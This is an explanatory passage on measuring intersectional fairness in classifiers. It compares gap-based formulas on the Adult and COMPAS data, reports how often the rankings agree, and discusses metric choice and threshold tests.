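The researchers tested seven standard kinds of model on real data from the Adult census dataset, whose labels are contested. Three were support vector classifiers, which separate high earners from others with a straight or curved boundary. The other four were a decision tree and three methods that combine many trees. All used the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The researchers compared true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by sex and race.

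The support vector classifier with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel was fairest by mutual information and by the largest pairwise gap, but most biased by every formula that counts gaps above a cutoff. The decision tree did badly when the researchers combined the sizes of the gaps, but it was fairest by the share of pairs more than 0.2 apart. When the researchers changed only the reference point and kept the method of combining gaps fixed, the fairest and most biased models still varied between formulas.

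A model can rank as the fairest by its largest gap between subgroups and the least fair by how many pairs of subgroups are far apart. Suppose one model identifies 40% of high earners in each of five subgroups and 75% in each of the other five. Its largest gap is 35 points, and 25 of the 45 pairs are more than 30 points apart. A second model identifies 60% in each of nine subgroups and 10% in the tenth. Its largest gap is 50 points, but only nine pairs are more than 30 points apart.

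The comparison-based formulas in this test used unweighted differences, so they included neither γ nor ε. The RBF classifier ranked first on the largest gap, but it might not have the lowest ε, because a small gap between two low rates can still be a large ratio.

Noise could also explain part of the disagreement. Lum and colleagues note that some groups defined by race and gender in Adult have fewer than 50 people. If 6% of a subgroup of 50 are high earners, the true positive rate depends on three people, and changing the prediction for one of them moves it by 33 percentage points, more than either cutoff in the experiment (0.2 and 0.3). They also found that true positive rates by race or by age in Adult were consistent with no disparity. The rankings show that an auditor can get contradictory answers from real data, but they don't establish which of the seven models treats people more equally.

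### How often the formulas agree

To see how common such conflicts are, Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random profiles for four subgroups and another 1,000 for eight. They ranked the profiles with several formulas and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of profile pairs that two formulas put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when the two shares are equal.

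| Subgroups | Kendall's τ between formulas | Pairs of profiles in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 6.5% to 13.5% |
| 8 | 0.49 to 0.79 | 10.5% to 25.5% |

(The last column follows from τ if no profiles tie.)

The formulas therefore usually agree about which of two profiles is fairer. But none of these values reaches 0.9, the level at which *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), a study of a different family of fairness measures, treats two rankings as equivalent. Agreement mostly kept falling as the researchers increased the number of subgroups from 2 to 20.

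Some of this decline is arithmetic, because the two measures can disagree more when there are more subgroups. With two subgroups of equal size, each one's distance from the average is exactly half the gap between them, so the reference point can't affect the ranking. With four equal subgroups, the largest distance from the average can be anywhere from 50% to 75% of the largest pairwise gap. The upper limit rises to 87.5% with eight subgroups and 95% with 20.

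The reference point seems to matter less than how the gaps are combined. When the researchers summed the gaps and switched from the average to pairwise comparison, no profile moved more than 285 places out of 1,000. When they kept the average and switched from summing the gaps to taking the largest, one profile moved 853 places. These figures describe only the most extreme cases. *Intersectional Fairness Score*, an earlier workshop paper by Monnier and George, compared the sum of distances from the average with the largest pairwise gap and found a τ of 0.75. That comparison changes both choices at once, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

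Random profiles are good evidence that the formulas aren't interchangeable, and they help find the patterns on which any two formulas disagree most. They are much weaker evidence of how often an auditor will find that two formulas conflict, because τ depends on which profiles the researchers sample.

Real subgroups share attributes, and their rates often follow a pattern. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) used such patterns to estimate a model's performance on very small subgroups, and its estimates were considerably more accurate than rates calculated separately for each subgroup. A regular pattern can also remove the disagreement between the two formulas. Suppose race and sex each have two values, their effects simply add up, and the four subgroups are equally large. The best-off and worst-off subgroups are then equally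 far from the average, so the largest distance from the average is half the largest pairwise gap. The two formulas would therefore rank models with such profiles in the same order, and τ would be 1.

Unequal subgroup sizes have the opposite effect, since they pull the population average towards the majority. Competing models also tend to fail on the same subgroups because they learn from the same data, so their profiles are more alike than random ones. It isn't clear whether real audits would produce more or fewer conflicts than the random profiles. A better test would rank many real models on several large datasets, with enough people in every subgroup to rule out noise.

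### Choosing a formula for a pattern

Monnier and colleagues advise auditors to decide which pattern of disparity would be worst in their setting, then choose a formula that penalises it. They don't regard any pattern as worse than the others in general.

| Pattern to avoid | Formulas they recommend |
|---|---|
| One subgroup far from the rest | Largest distance from the average, or the share of pairs above a high cutoff |
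| Two or more blocks of subgroups | Sum of distances from the average, or the share of subgroups farther from it than a low cutoff |
| Small gaps between all subgroups | Sum of pairwise gaps, or the share of pairs above a low cutoff |

Monnier and colleagues give two examples. In criminal justice, with the COMPAS data, the main concern might be wrongful imprisonment. The auditor would compare false positive rates and try to prevent any one subgroup from having a much higher risk than the others. For this, they suggest measuring the share of subgroup pairs whose gap exceeds a high cutoff. For income, with the Adult data, the concern might be broad and persistent inequality. The auditor would compare how often the model predicts a high income for each subgroup defined by sex, race and marital status, then add up all the pairwise gaps.

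The income advice is reasonable, but the sum is hard to compare across audits because it grows with the number of subgroups. If two subgroups are 0.8 apart and the auditor splits each into halves with the same rates, the sum rises from 0.8 to 3.2 even though no one's treatment has changed.

The criminal justice advice doesn't fit its purpose. Suppose one of ten subgroups has a false positive rate of 60% and the other nine have 10%. With a cutoff of 30 points, nine of the 45 pairs count, so the score is 20%. If the worst-off subgroup's rate rises to 90%, the score is still 20%. Two blocks of five subgroups, with rates of 10% and 45%, would score 56%, although no subgroup has a rate as high as 60%. The score also becomes less sensitive to a single badly treated subgroup as the number of subgroups grows, and would be 10% if there were 20 subgroups instead of ten. Both ε and the largest distance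 from the average, which the researchers also recommend for this pattern, would increase when the worst-off subgroup's rate rises from 60% to 90%.

γ penalises an isolated subgroup only if it is fairly large, but with single-attribute groups on the list it also penalises blocks that share an attribute. ε responds to an isolated subgroup of any size but doesn't distinguish it from a block.

Wang and colleagues suggest choosing which subgroups to compare based on context, instead of always comparing those with the highest and lowest rates. Social scientists might compare working-class women with working-class men, for example, to answer a particular question. Wang and colleagues also warn that always using white men as the reference group can reinforce the idea that white men are the norm.

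### Whether one score is enough

Some tasks require a single number. A training algorithm needs a penalty to reduce, and a developer with hundreds of candidate models can't study a table for each. Monnier and colleagues add that many companies select models in automated workflows, where nobody looks closely at the context. These are reasons to use a score during development, but not in a report on a finished system. The Adult test had 45 pairwise gaps but only ten subgroup rates, which fit easily in a table.

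A score can also improve while the order of the groups stays the same. Wang and colleagues tried five methods for making models fairer on US census income data with four subgroups, Black and white women and men. Four methods reduced the largest gap in true positive rates from 13.9 points to between 2.8 and 6.7. But under every method, the subgroup with the lowest share of high earners in the data ranked lower on average than the one with the highest share. Under the method with the smallest gap, their average ranks were 3.0 and 1.6 out of four. If many employers and lenders used models like these, the same people would face these small disadvantages repeatedly.

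In a related test with more subgroups, Wang and colleagues measured how closely the order of the true positive rates followed the order of incomes in the data. The method that did best on this measure did not have the smallest maximum gap. They recommend reporting one or two extra measures of this kind during development, and the results for every subgroup before deployment. Neither ε nor γ shows whether the rates follow the order of incomes, because neither records which subgroups have the higher rates.

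Himmelreich and colleagues suggest a score with no reference point. Each subgroup has to reach a minimum level, and a statistical test decides whether it does. In the lenient version, a model passes unless the data show that some subgroup is below the minimum. In the strict version, it passes only if the data show that every subgroup is above it. Suppose the minimum is 70%, and the model is right for 12 of the 20 people in a subgroup. Their rate is 60%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. The subgroup passes the lenient test because its true rate could be above 70%, and fails the strict one because it could also be below. A subgroup with an observed rate of 80% would need at least 44 people to pass the strict test.
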